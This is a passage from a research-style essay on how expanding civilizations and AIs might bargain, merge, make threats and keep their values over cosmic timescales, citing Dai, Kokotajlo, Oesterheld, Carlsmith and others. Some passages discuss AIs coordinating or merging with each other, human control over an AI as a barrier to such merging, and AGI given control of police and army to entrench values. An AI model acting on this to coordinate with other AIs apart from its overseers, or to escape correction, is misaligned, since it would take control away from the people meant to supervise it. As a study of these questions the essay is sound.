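While the two sides can still observe each other, the threat of retaliation could deter cheating. Suppose value builds up evenly over time. A cheat then gains at a rate of 20 until the neighbour notices and responds, and loses at a rate of 60 from then on, so cheating benefits the cheat only if the delay takes up more than three quarters of the remaining time. Between galaxies a few million light years apart, the delay is only several million years. But once Ord's era of isolation begins, in about 150 billion years, civilizations in different groups of galaxies will no longer be able to check on each other. Small stars will still be shining long after that, and civilizations could save fuel to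 use even later, so much of the deal's value may come after checking becomes impossible. If each side expects the other to cheat then, both also have less reason to keep the deal beforehand.

### Building a joint successor

A merger would solve this problem, because an agent that values what each founder valued has no reason to cheat either one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this choice to the one facing two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the permanent effort of getting managers and employees to serve the owners' interests.

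Artificial agents might avoid agency costs. Two of them could together build a new AI that maximizes a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and property. Each founder would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. If that's right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge until only one was left.

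Minds that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone has done so. Dai notes that this process might stop when two groups remain, since no third party would be left. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai adds that an AI whose makers can still shut it down or alter it may be unable to merge with one that nobody controls. A civilization that keeps its machines under control might therefore find it harder to merge with others.

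LessWrong's *values handshakes* gives the idea its popular name and quotes an example by the essayist Scott Alexander. A human-built AI that wants paperclips meets an AI from Andromeda that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves into one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The merged AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits better, whereas two AIs that split the universe would have to trade to do this. It also acts as one agent toward third parties, which would be valuable where three regions meet.

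A weighted sum of the two goals would not produce the 60-40 mix. If the merged AI maximized 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, and all matter was equally good for making either, it would make only paperclips, because each one adds more to the total than a thumbtack. With equal weights, it would have no preference among mixes. The founders therefore have to write the division into the agreement or give the merged AI a goal such as p^0.6 · t^0.4, where p and t are the shares of matter used for paperclips and thumbtacks. That expression is highest when the split is 60-40.

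Dai found a related problem later in 2008, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Suppose one AI succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another only if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged AI that maximized the sum of their goals would pursue whichever had the better chance, even if the difference was tiny. The AI whose goal had the slightly worse chance would expect this and refuse to merge. Dai concluded that the usual definition of rationality may be too narrow for agents that represent groups. A simpler answer is for the two AIs to toss a coin they both trust, then build a merged AI that pursues only the winner's goal, which gives each an even chance of complete success.

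Differences in belief can also block a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. Its contents are worth 3 to each AI, and each attempt to open it uses up something worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Acting separately, each would try, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from an attempt. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and leave the safe alone. Knowing this, neither AI would agree to merge.

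The successor can judge how well a plan serves each founder by that founder's own beliefs, rather than averaging their beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives this as part of an efficient joint policy for two players with different beliefs. If the founders disagree about the combination to a safe, the successor would try both guesses under a plan that gives the contents to whichever founder is right. The weight on each founder's interests also shifts as evidence comes in. If one founder gave an 80% chance to what actually happened and the other gave it 20%, equal weights would become four to one in favor of the first. Both would accept these terms in advance, since each expects its own predictions to do better. For civilizations that disagree about the distant future, this could amount to betting most of their influence.

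Merging regions would also be much slower than merging two machines. Settlers at the border can sign an agreement, but the news travels inward at the speed of light. In a region with a radius of a billion light years, near the upper end of Hanson and colleagues' estimates, the news would take more than a billion years to reach the centre. It would never reach some parts of Olson's largest regions. Such a region could merge completely only if its founders had given every probe instructions about which terms to accept. Otherwise the deal would bind only the part that agreed to it, and a merger would produce a joint zone that grew outward from the border.

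### Why negotiations could fail

Even superintelligent neighbours might not be able to check what they are agreeing to. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out that AIs may not have explicit goals to combine, and that expecting them to understand each other by reading source code is like expecting humans to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. This is a good objection to the idea that systems like today's could merge easily, but it is weaker against civilizations with millions of years to study the problem, particularly since they could design their merged successor to be easy to inspect.

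It would be harder to check that each founder had handed over everything. Millidge's dispersed civilization keeps spare industry out of sight, which would make it hard to audit as well as hard to destroy. A founder could sign the merger but keep a few thousand hidden factories. The stronger the defence, the less dangerous these factories would be to the successor, but the founder could still enjoy the shared galaxies while keeping others for itself.

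Private information can also prevent a deal. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that roughly matches their odds of winning to a war. Civilizations may not know each other's strength, and they have reasons to mislead each other about what they want. Suppose one side in the example with 200 galaxies claims the hybrid is worth only 0.6 per galaxy to it, when the true figure is 0.8. The Nash solution based on this claim gives that side 12.5 galaxies of its own and applies the hybrid to the rest. The liar gets 162.5 instead of 160, and the honest side gets 150.

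Greater intelligence might not prevent these failures. Macé and colleagues argue in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that there may be no single rational way to negotiate. Even arbitrarily capable agents could start from different assumptions, or take different shortcuts when they run out of computing power, and so make incompatible demands.

### Commitment races

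A negotiator can sometimes win by giving up the freedom to compromise. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve or crash. Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences therefore have a strong reason to commit themselves before others do. If they rush, they may commit before thinking carefully, and two of them may commit at the same time without knowing about each other.

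Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash solution gives. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They meet years later and end up in an all-out war.

These two ideas of fairness can be quite close. Suppose that the hybrid is worth 0.9 per galaxy to civilization A and 0.6 to civilization B, and that each would again get 100 without a deal. Both solutions use the hybrid in most galaxies and give the rest to B, which benefits less from sharing:

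| Rule | Shared galaxies | Galaxies for B alone | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 181 | 19 | 162.5 | 127.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 167 | 33 | 150 | 133.3 |
| No deal | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If A has committed to rejecting anything below 162.5, and B anything below 133.3, no division satisfies both and each gets 100. A gives up at least 50 in a dispute over 12.5, and B gives up at least 27.8 in a dispute over 5.6. They will do even worse if they have also promised to punish unfair demands.

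Neighbouring regions would find this hard to avoid. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, because neither can see the other's commitment until later. The delay might be a fraction of a second between computers, but it is millions of years between galaxies. An expanding civilization may also have to set its bargaining policy before it launches its first probes, hundreds of millions of years before it meets anyone, because most settlers at the border can't get instructions from home.

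Each side could promise to drop its demand if the other turned out to have made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough, since a side known to back down invites high demands. The two sides could also observe a waiting period before announced commitments become binding. For galaxies 3 million light years apart, it would have to last several million years, which would matter little to civilizations this patient. But both sides must already have adopted the rule, and a side that made a binding commitment before learning of the rule would still have an advantage.

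Kokotajlo is unsure how serious a problem the race to commit first is. Committing first helps only against opponents who give in, so a civilization that expects to meet others who refuse on principle to reward bullies would gain little from it and could get into many pointless fights. This is a reason for optimism, although Kokotajlo's example shows that agents who punish bullies can also end up at war.

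### Threats

Threats let one side gain from the other's goals. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares deeply about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably wish Alice had never existed, whereas in ordinary trade both sides are glad to have met.

Strong defences don't protect against this kind of threat, because the threatener can do the harm inside its own region. A civilization that wanted to fill the universe with happy minds could be vulnerable to a neighbour that threatened to fill its own galaxies with miserable ones. The neighbour would only need to know something about what the target hates and commit credibly to doing it.

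A civilization that never gives in to threats leaves others no reason to make them, provided they learn of this policy before committing to a threat. Otherwise they may carry it out. Forethought also doubts that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, since some would expect to profit from making them.

### Making failure less costly

*Safe Pareto improvements* are meant to reduce the damage from failed bargaining without settling who should get what. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they can adopt it without agreeing on what would have happened.

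*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) explains the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

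The countries can change this by giving their representatives new instructions. Neither may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face exactly the same strategic choice as before, so they should make the same demands:

| What the representatives do | Result under the old instructions | Result under the new instructions |
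|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each (war) | 1 each (no war) |
| Only one demands | 2 for that side, 0 for the other | 2 for that side, 0 for the other |
| Both hold back | 1 each | 1 each |

The new instructions are never worse for either country, and they remove the war. This assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its new instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that sent an army against an unarmed rival would get 5 and the rival would get −5.

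A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an agent that comes to care about preventing something harmless as much as it cares about preventing the real harm. The civilization that wants happy minds might make itself as averse to its neighbour building huge cubes of salt as it is to its neighbour creating miserable minds. The neighbour could then extract just as much by threatening to build the cubes, but if the bargaining failed, the universe would contain salt cubes instead of miserable minds. The neighbour must believe the new aversion is real, and the harmless threat must take slightly fewer resources to carry out than the real one, or the neighbour has no reason to switch.

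Another version keeps each side's demands but adds a rule for handling clashes between them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and co-authors, calls this renegotiation. Each agent commits to follow its original plan, but if the plans lead to conflict, each proposes outcomes that are better for both, and they accept one if their proposals match. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one agent sets off a doomsday device under the original plans. With renegotiation, they still fight for control, but without the device. Under the paper's conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demands.

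*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method to players who can pay each other. The players commit in advance to turn the result of a symbolic game into real actions and payments, and then play that game. In the paper's version of Chicken, a crash gives both players −9, two swerves give 3 each, and if only one player swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. In the symbolic game, every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so a crash gives −2 each, two swerves give 4 each, and a single swerve gives 3 to the player who swerves and 5 to the other. The players have no reason to change their strategy, since the structure of the game is the same, and no result is worse for either of them than in the original game.

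In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did. Civilizations could pay each other by handing over control of border galaxies or by changing how they use their own galaxies. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that players who can sell an outsider a contract tied to the game's outcome have a safe improvement in almost any game, unless one side's gain always equals the other's loss. A third civilization could be the outsider if it were close enough.

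Safe improvements leave much unsolved. The parties may have several to choose from and disagree about which to use. Each side may also demand more if conflict becomes less harmful, as people sometimes take more risks when they have insurance. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to take part only if this doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands, and nobody has settled how to guarantee that.

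All these methods also rely on commitments that the other side can verify, so light delay is a problem for them too. Surrogate goals may work only if a civilization adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A civilization that tried to protect its values by forbidding its probes ever to change their goals could accidentally rule out surrogate goals.

### Cooperating before contact

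In the prisoner's dilemma over hybrid galaxies, each civilization can run the hybrid in its own region without meeting the other. If both care about what happens everywhere, each would prefer that both run it, even if no signal can ever pass between them. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that this might be enough for them to cooperate.

The argument depends on which decision theory is right. In causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter, so a civilization whose partner is unreachable should use its galaxies only for its own goals. In evidential decision theory, what the act is evidence for also matters. If a distant civilization reasons much as we do, our decision to cooperate is evidence that it cooperates too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

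The hybrid example shows how much similarity this takes. Running the hybrid at home costs us 20, because our 100 galaxies give us 80 instead of 100. If the distant civilization also runs it, we gain 80. Suppose that our choosing the hybrid raises the probability that they choose it by c. On the evidential view, we should choose it if

80c > 20

which means that c must be more than 0.25. In general, c must exceed (1 − h)/h. At h = 0.5 this would require perfect correlation, and even then there would be nothing to gain. With many partners, a much weaker correlation with each could be enough, but a single hybrid would have to suit all of them. Oesterheld concludes that everyone should maximize the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' goals, which is the form that Harsanyi's theorem would give a single merged agent.

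This argument is fragile. A causal decision theorist will reject its first step. Even on the evidential view, minds that evolved separately may reason too differently for our choice to tell us much about theirs. A civilization that concludes its partners will cooperate anyway may be tempted to cheat, and cheating would be evidence that similar partners will cheat too. The argument also gives no reason to cooperate to civilizations that care only about their own region, since a distant partner can offer them nothing they want.

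Cooperators also need to know each other's values. Buhler thinks research on evolution and the selection effects of expansion could narrow these down. One commenter replied that any superintelligence we build will be much better at inferring alien values than we are, and that current ideas about aliens are largely guesswork. Both points seem right, but the first assumes we don't lock in a bargaining policy beforehand. Kokotajlo thinks this kind of reasoning could make commitment races worse, because if distant agents base their decisions on predictions of our thoughts, we can't bluff and may feel pressure to commit before thinking further.

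Bostrom (2024), in the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that cooperation at the largest scale may already exist. Bostrom's "cosmic host" is whatever entity or group of entities has preferences and agreements that dominate the cosmos. It could consist of galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists because it could exist in several independent ways. For example, the universe may be infinite, in which case it almost certainly contains very advanced civilizations.

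The members of this host might follow shared norms. Advanced societies could converge on similar values, or work out rules through contact, as people do. They could also coordinate by modelling each other's choices, much as Oesterheld's cooperators do. The host could even influence regions it can't reach by making what it does in its own galaxies depend on how it expects outsiders to behave. Outsiders who care about those galaxies would take that into account. Bostrom concludes that we have practical and moral reasons to make sure any superintelligence we build is a "good cosmic citizen" that respects these norms and contributes to the wider community without insisting on its own way.

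Bostrom expects a host to care more about how cooperative a newcomer is than about its exact goals. It would help if the newcomer wanted only modest resources. Most humans would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so they are easy to satisfy and would make good neighbours. An AI that always wanted more would take the gamble if it yielded slightly more than one galaxy on average, and would be harder to live with.

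The weakest step is the inference from the existence of powerful minds to norms that concern us. Bostrom allows that the host might be uncoordinated or at war with itself. Most minds in an infinite universe will never be in causal contact with us, so their norms give us practical reasons only if coordination through mutual modelling works. The objections to Oesterheld apply here too. Simulators are an exception, since they could intervene directly. For any norm we imagine, we can also imagine a host that wants the opposite. Norms that reflect power could also be bad, and the moral reason to follow them would then be weak.

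Bostrom replies that a superintelligence would be better than us at working out the norms, and that we can keep our options open in the meantime. This makes the proposal more cautious than it first appears. But until something more capable than a human can identify the norms, the proposal gives little guidance beyond being cooperative and not too greedy.

A shared norm about territory would be particularly useful, because neighbours could know where their border should be before they met. "Whoever arrives first owns the galaxy" is a natural candidate, since it is simple and both sides can often check it. But Bostrom lists several other ways to divide influence, including one vote per civilization, one vote per unit of energy, and extra votes for those who came first. He warns against insisting on whichever we find most appealing. A trapped latecomer would do far better if each civilization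 had an equal vote than if the first to arrive owned the galaxy. If two neighbours inferred different rules and each bound itself to enforce its own, they would be in the same position as Kokotajlo's two AIs.

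## Which values fill a region and whether they last

The border between two civilizations determines which one owns a galaxy, and what happens there then depends on the owner's values. Those values may differ from the founders'. Settlers at the edge of a region can be billions of years and thousands of copies removed from whoever launched the first probe, and their values could have changed at every step.

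### The race at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that settlers at the leading edge of an expansion will come to care mainly about staying there, whatever the founders wanted. The argument assumes that settlers' values vary or mutate and that each colony is free to act on its own. It also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed star systems, so whoever lands first keeps them. Finally, the expansion must last long enough for selection to shape it before it runs into another one.

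In the model, a colony lands in a star system, grows for a while, and then turns its resources into seeds that fly on to other systems. At the frontier, where every target is still free, the number of new colonies it can expect to found is

G = R / (C · A)

where R is what the colony can spend at launch, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. Waiting longer raises R but loses time.

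Suppose G is 3 at the frontier, so the number of colonies triples every generation. Some colonies could then launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and still leave at least one descendant. Those descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1, when each colony launches a huge number of seeds and only one of them, on average, founds a new colony. By then, the settlers have put all the resources they could have used for other things into speed.

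Settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' values, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building anything that lasts. They would leave unused any resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's mass. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. He offered this process as one way a wave of settlers could have passed through our neighbourhood and left it looking empty.

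Slower settlers with other values could then use what the first wave left. If they set out from the same place at the same time and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would reach about half its volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Hanson says the paper does not properly model such later waves. The paper also leaves out collisions with other civilizations and the possibility that colonies coordinate.

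Selection also takes many generations. Sandberg notes that Hanson's settlers travel in short hops, whereas long-range settlement involves few generations. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 10 light years takes about 10,000 generations. Spreading a billion light years from galaxy to galaxy in hops of 10 million light years takes 100, and a probe that flies straight to its target takes one.

A faster variant also needs time to spread sideways. On a smooth spherical front, it spreads along the same logarithmic spirals that bound a fast region growing around a slow one. If it travels λ times as fast as its neighbours and first appears at a distance r₀ from home, then by the time the others have reached a distance r, it holds every direction within an angle

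φ = √(λ² − 1) · ln(r/r₀)

of where it started. Its share of the frontier is (1 − cos φ)/2, which gives these values:

| Speed advantage | Share if it appears a thousandth of the way out | Share if it appears a tenth of the way out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 10% | all of it | 25% |

A single late mutant therefore changes little, but an early one can take over most of a region if it is fast enough. Near the speed of light, mutants can gain little speed: they can travel at most about 1% faster than a civilization that already travels at 99% of the speed of light. Selection on speed is a bigger concern if practical probes are slow, or if many mutants appear while the region is still small.

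A founder could also prevent the variation in the first place. According to *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the mix of "personalities" among future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Selection affects living things on Earth so strongly because they coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe. A civilization that sent out only identical, carefully checked probes would coordinate much more widely, so selection would probably affect it less.

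### More territory for more expansionist values

Others have extended this reasoning from settlers to whole civilizations. A civilization that sees spreading as good in itself will probably settle more galaxies than one that regards settlement as a kind of pollution. If so, expansionist civilizations will end up with a larger share of the settled galaxies than their share of all civilizations.

This is nearly a truism. How much it matters depends on how much more the winners end up with than the losers, and the largest gap by far is between civilizations that expand and those that stay home. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each expanding civilization will eventually control at least 100,000 galaxies, while one that stays home has at most one. But this filters out civilizations that don't want more resources, or don't want them enough, and selects for little else about their values. Nearly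 all others get through, whether they want paperclips, happy minds or cathedrals.

An expanding civilization that meets nobody gains a lot from speed, because the volume it fills grows with the cube of its speed. Going 10% faster brings a third more volume. If values determined speed, the most impatient civilizations would dominate. But if all of them reach the same practical speed limit, how much space each one gets depends on when it starts. In the toy case where civilizations start at random, one that starts at the beginning gets about 40 times as much space on average as one that starts after half of space has been claimed. Most of the variation in starting dates probably comes from astronomy and evolution. For example, if complex cells happened to appear a billion years early on some planet, its inhabitants would have an enormous advantage whatever their ethics.

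Values can still affect when a civilization starts expanding by making it hesitate, but it loses very little by hesitating on a human timescale. With expansion at 90% of the speed of light, even the latecomer with a rival 3 billion light years away would lose only about 0.3% of its final volume by debating for another million years. So there is little selection against thinking carefully first, but a lot against thinking for several hundred million years.

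Selection also acts on values long before a civilization launches its first probe. Evolution favours values that help genes spread, and culture then changes those values in ways that are harder to predict. Civilizations whose values lead to nuclear war may destroy themselves. AI could then undo much of the effect of this selection. If developers often fail to give AIs the goals they intended, the values that leave the home planet may have little to do with the ones that evolved there.

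Technology could also filter out some values. Nobody knows how many ways there are to build a mature intelligence. If the only way requires creating enormous numbers of suffering minds, civilizations that refuse to do this would never compete with those that do. If there are several ways, a scrupulous civilization could take a slower one and still claim nearly as much space, since delay seems to matter little.

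There may be less selection if advanced minds all discover the same moral truth and are persuaded by it. But knowing this truth wouldn't make a civilization's probes any faster, so a few civilizations that remained unpersuaded could still take much of the space.

If no group has fixed a civilization's values, selection can be much stronger within it than between civilizations, because it contains many more competing groups and they compete closely for a long time. If one group fixes the values before space settlement begins, this internal selection mostly stops. On Earth, the people trying to control advanced AI may be more power-hungry than average, but probably not drastically so. Selection pressure would be stronger later if rival groups sent out their own probes and one group was willing to skip safety checks that the others insisted on.

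### Expanding first and choosing later

A patient civilization can avoid most of this selection by expanding like its most aggressive rival until no free galaxies are left, and only then using its galaxies for what it wants. Until then, a civilization that wants to fill its galaxies with people leading rich, happy lives would do best with the same probes, sent at the same speed, as one that only wants to spread.

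The happy civilization's probes have to carry an extra instruction about what to do later, which might add a billionth to their data. Each probe already has to carry an artificial intelligence, star maps and the designs for an entire industry. These might fill exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and the data are only a small part of the probe. The instruction could also be very short if it just told the settlers to obey a longer message that arrives later.

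If all this slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after a trip of 10 billion light years. Chance variations in dust or in the spacing of stars would matter far more. The event horizon would also stop both sides' expansion long before so small a difference in speed could let the faster side surround the slower one.

The patient civilization would still burn a lot of resources near the start, when it can use each galaxy it settles to reach many others. It would burn less as free space ran out, and it would have no reason to burn the last galaxies it settled. Much of a region consists of galaxies settled late, because half the volume of a sphere lies in the outermost 21% of its radius.

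This takes a great deal of self-control, which is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. It also assumes that the instruction remains intact during the trip, and that defences are strong enough for settlers to stop racing without losing their galaxies to someone who hasn't stopped.

Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) discusses a general version of this reply, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer would do everything the maximizer does until the end, and then build something better than paperclips.

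Carlsmith separates failures of this assumption from races that leave everyone worse off. If two civilizations each burn half their galaxies to outrun the other, both would rather agree to slow down. Better technology for making binding promises might solve this problem of trust, but no deal can help if one side prefers the waste.

### Rivals that enjoy the waste

Carlsmith uses the word "locusts" for agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, with no further use for them. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. A paperclip maximizer would strongly object to this and gladly sign a treaty against it, but a locust would have no reason to sign. A locust would also gladly join an arms race, since it likes building weapons.

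How much a locust gains from this depends on how much speed the extra burning adds. Anyone who wants resources will burn more fuel for speed as long as the galaxies gained are worth more than the fuel. The locust differs only in continuing to burn more after the extra galaxies are worth less than the fuel. If probes already travel at 99% of the speed of light, even unlimited fuel adds at most 1% to their speed, which gives a civilization that meets nobody 3% more volume. If a locust with that advantage started at the same time as a slower civilization 3 billion light years away, it would take only roughly 4% of the territory the slower one would have had.

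The locust could have a much larger advantage if attacking is easy, because its neighbours would then have to arm themselves against an enemy that will not negotiate. In the comments on the talk, one reader gives an 80% chance that defence is much easier, and so expects unrestrained competition with locusts to lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is more cautious, noting that people seem surprisingly confident about space warfare, which nobody has tried.

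Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values might lose:

- Rules against lying, stealing or killing rule out some effective strategies.
- The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that a good agent would want to avoid for its own sake.
- Protecting fragile beings, such as biological humans, creates a weakness that enemies can exploit.
- An agent that doesn't care whether its values drift saves the expense of preventing it.
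- Some values may simply be easier to spread by persuasion.
- Agents that don't stop to reflect may win races even if they later regret the result.

Moral restrictions on expansion would affect a region differently depending on whether they put places off limits or cause delays. A civilization that refused to settle any galaxy with native life could still expand around those galaxies, though a neighbour might take them. If one galaxy in a hundred had native life, the civilization would lose about 1% of its volume. A rule that every settlement must wait for permission from home would lose it most of a fast-growing region, because most of the region could never send a question home and get an answer. So good values would probably do best if founders worked out their restrictions before launch and gave the probes clear rules.

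Carlsmith admits that locusts are a somewhat convenient example, since anyone arguing against the strategy-stealing assumption can choose the hardest rival to beat. Real competition involves only some of the possible values and might never produce a pure locust. Values also may not fall on a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Similarly, one kind of civilization could beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

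There is still a gradual pull toward the locusts' values. Agents that seek power as a means can start to value it for itself, and those that do may gain an advantage. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require restricting competition a good deal, for example by preventing anyone from creating locust-like agents. But the power to do this could also produce a tyranny or stop all exploration and learning.

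A civilization could impose such limits within its own borders before it expands, but it can't impose them on an independent civilization billions of light years away. When an audience member asked about this, Carlsmith agreed that a civilization that had held back its own competitiveness could lose to alien locusts or get caught in wasteful arms races with them. He suspects that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach. For those who think otherwise, the best policy is probably to restrain competition at home while keeping the speed and defences that other civilizations might make necessary.

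### Competition that produces cooperation

The history of life is evidence against the idea that competition eliminates everything except growth. Plankton have competed fiercely for sunlight and nutrients for billions of years in what looks like a uniform ocean, yet there are thousands of species. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be good at everything. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit it or defend against it, and it loses some of its advantage.

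Competition also produced human values. People who helped each other did better than people who fought alone, so affection, loyalty and anger at cheats spread. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and honour, which made it easier for strangers to work together. On this view, many competing AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

Agents would develop moral values through cooperation only under particular conditions. They need roughly equal power, since an agent that can ignore all the others has no need to cooperate. They need to gain from working together, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated, and communicate well enough to make agreements. They also need to be limited in how much they can calculate. Humans follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because nobody can work out the consequences of every theft. A mind that could do so might cooperate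 almost all the time without having anything we would recognize as a moral value.

An intergalactic frontier meets few of these conditions. Two settlers who race for the same galaxy may never meet again, and a message about a cheat takes millions of years to reach the next galaxy. Hanson's frontier is therefore about the worst place for cooperation to evolve. A settled galaxy is much better, because its inhabitants are neighbours for billions of years and can exchange messages within 100,000 years or so, or within hours if they live around the same star. If competition does produce recognizable values, they are more likely to develop in settled galaxies than on the frontier.

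Artificial minds might also depart from this history. They could read each other's thoughts, which would make cheating difficult, or they could merge, which would leave fewer separate agents to cooperate. Humans' cooperative values evolved to help groups, often against other groups, so a civilization that was very kind to its own members could still treat other civilizations terribly.

### Keeping the same values for a billion years

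Selection would have little variation to act on if a civilization could copy its values perfectly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do what humans can do across nearly all fields, would make this possible. They claim that institutions built on AGI could, with high probability, pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

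Lock-in in this sense means that a wide range of outcomes is possible before some date, and far fewer are likely after it. Some things can still change after that date. For example, a constitution that allowed its citizens to revise their ethics by open debate could itself be locked in.

A civilization that wants to store its values has to specify them in detail, and a short text would leave too much room for argument about what its words mean. The civilization could instead preserve whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AIs designed for the purpose, and ask them to judge new cases. *AGI and lock-in* gives examples of what such a system might protect, including democratic decision-making, a ban on some weapons, reverence for a particular religion, and whatever a certain group of people would have wanted.

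The next task is to prevent copying errors. Suppose that each stored copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year, and that once a year a machine compares eleven copies and restores whatever the majority say. The majority is wrong only if at least six copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about

462 × (10⁻⁶)⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁴

With eleven copies of an exabyte of data, the chance of even one lasting error over a billion years would be about four in a million. No living thing copies itself nearly this accurately. Storing eleven copies would also take very few resources, so probes need not undergo the random mutation that drives evolution on Earth.

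This calculation assumes that copies fail independently. A design flaw or a saboteur could affect all of them at once, and keeping them in different places helps only if the cause doesn't reach every place.

The institution also has to act on the stored values and survive. Finnveden and colleagues discuss what has made past institutions unstable, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion, and changes in technology or society that favoured new values. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced technology could weaken most of these causes. Digital rulers don't age. A regime that designs its own citizens and soldiers can make them loyal, so it would hardly need to watch them. Once a civilization has discovered nearly everything it can, few new inventions remain to upset the balance of power.

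Forethought describes how a government might make its values last. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control over the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. The working AIs may drift as they learn, so the government would regularly load the original to check them. This would be like being able to ask the American founders what they meant, instead of relying on judges to interpret the text.

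A government may also extend its hold on power in stages. Forethought imagines one that secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If the periods keep doubling, 27 of them cover more than a billion years. But the government has to succeed at every stage. If its chance of success is 90% each time, its chance of getting through all 27 is only 6%. If it is 99% each time, the overall chance is 76%. So the argument works only if the government gets better at keeping power over time, which is plausible once it has superintelligent help but far from guaranteed.

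The same method could work across a region that light takes billions of years to cross. Each settlement would carry the original constitution and the minds that interpret it, so the settlements would stay similar without communicating.

Settlers in two galaxies see different things and meet different neighbours, so even with identical instructions, the stored judges in each may reach different conclusions about a question the founders never considered. These differences can build up if the judges remember their earlier rulings, but judges who start afresh each time can't learn from experience. An extreme solution would be to forbid any reasoning that could change values, but that would prevent progress in philosophy, and the founders might be wrong about something important.

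Small failures can also add up during expansion. If one new settlement in a thousand drifted away from the founders' values and passed the change on, about 10% of lineages would have changed after 100 generations, and almost all after 10,000. Long hops mean fewer generations, so they protect values as well as weakening selection. After the frontier has closed, a settlement that drifts has no free galaxies left to spread its values to, so if defences are strong, the damage would usually stay in one galaxy.

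Deliberate change is harder to prevent than accidental change, because even a civilization with a perfect record of its values can decide to stop following it. Part of a civilization might start to reproduce for its own benefit, as cancer cells do in a body. The rulers might change their minds, or they might modify themselves to show loyalty to a cause in a way that leaves them unable to want to change back. A neighbouring civilization might persuade them to change, or offer a merger.

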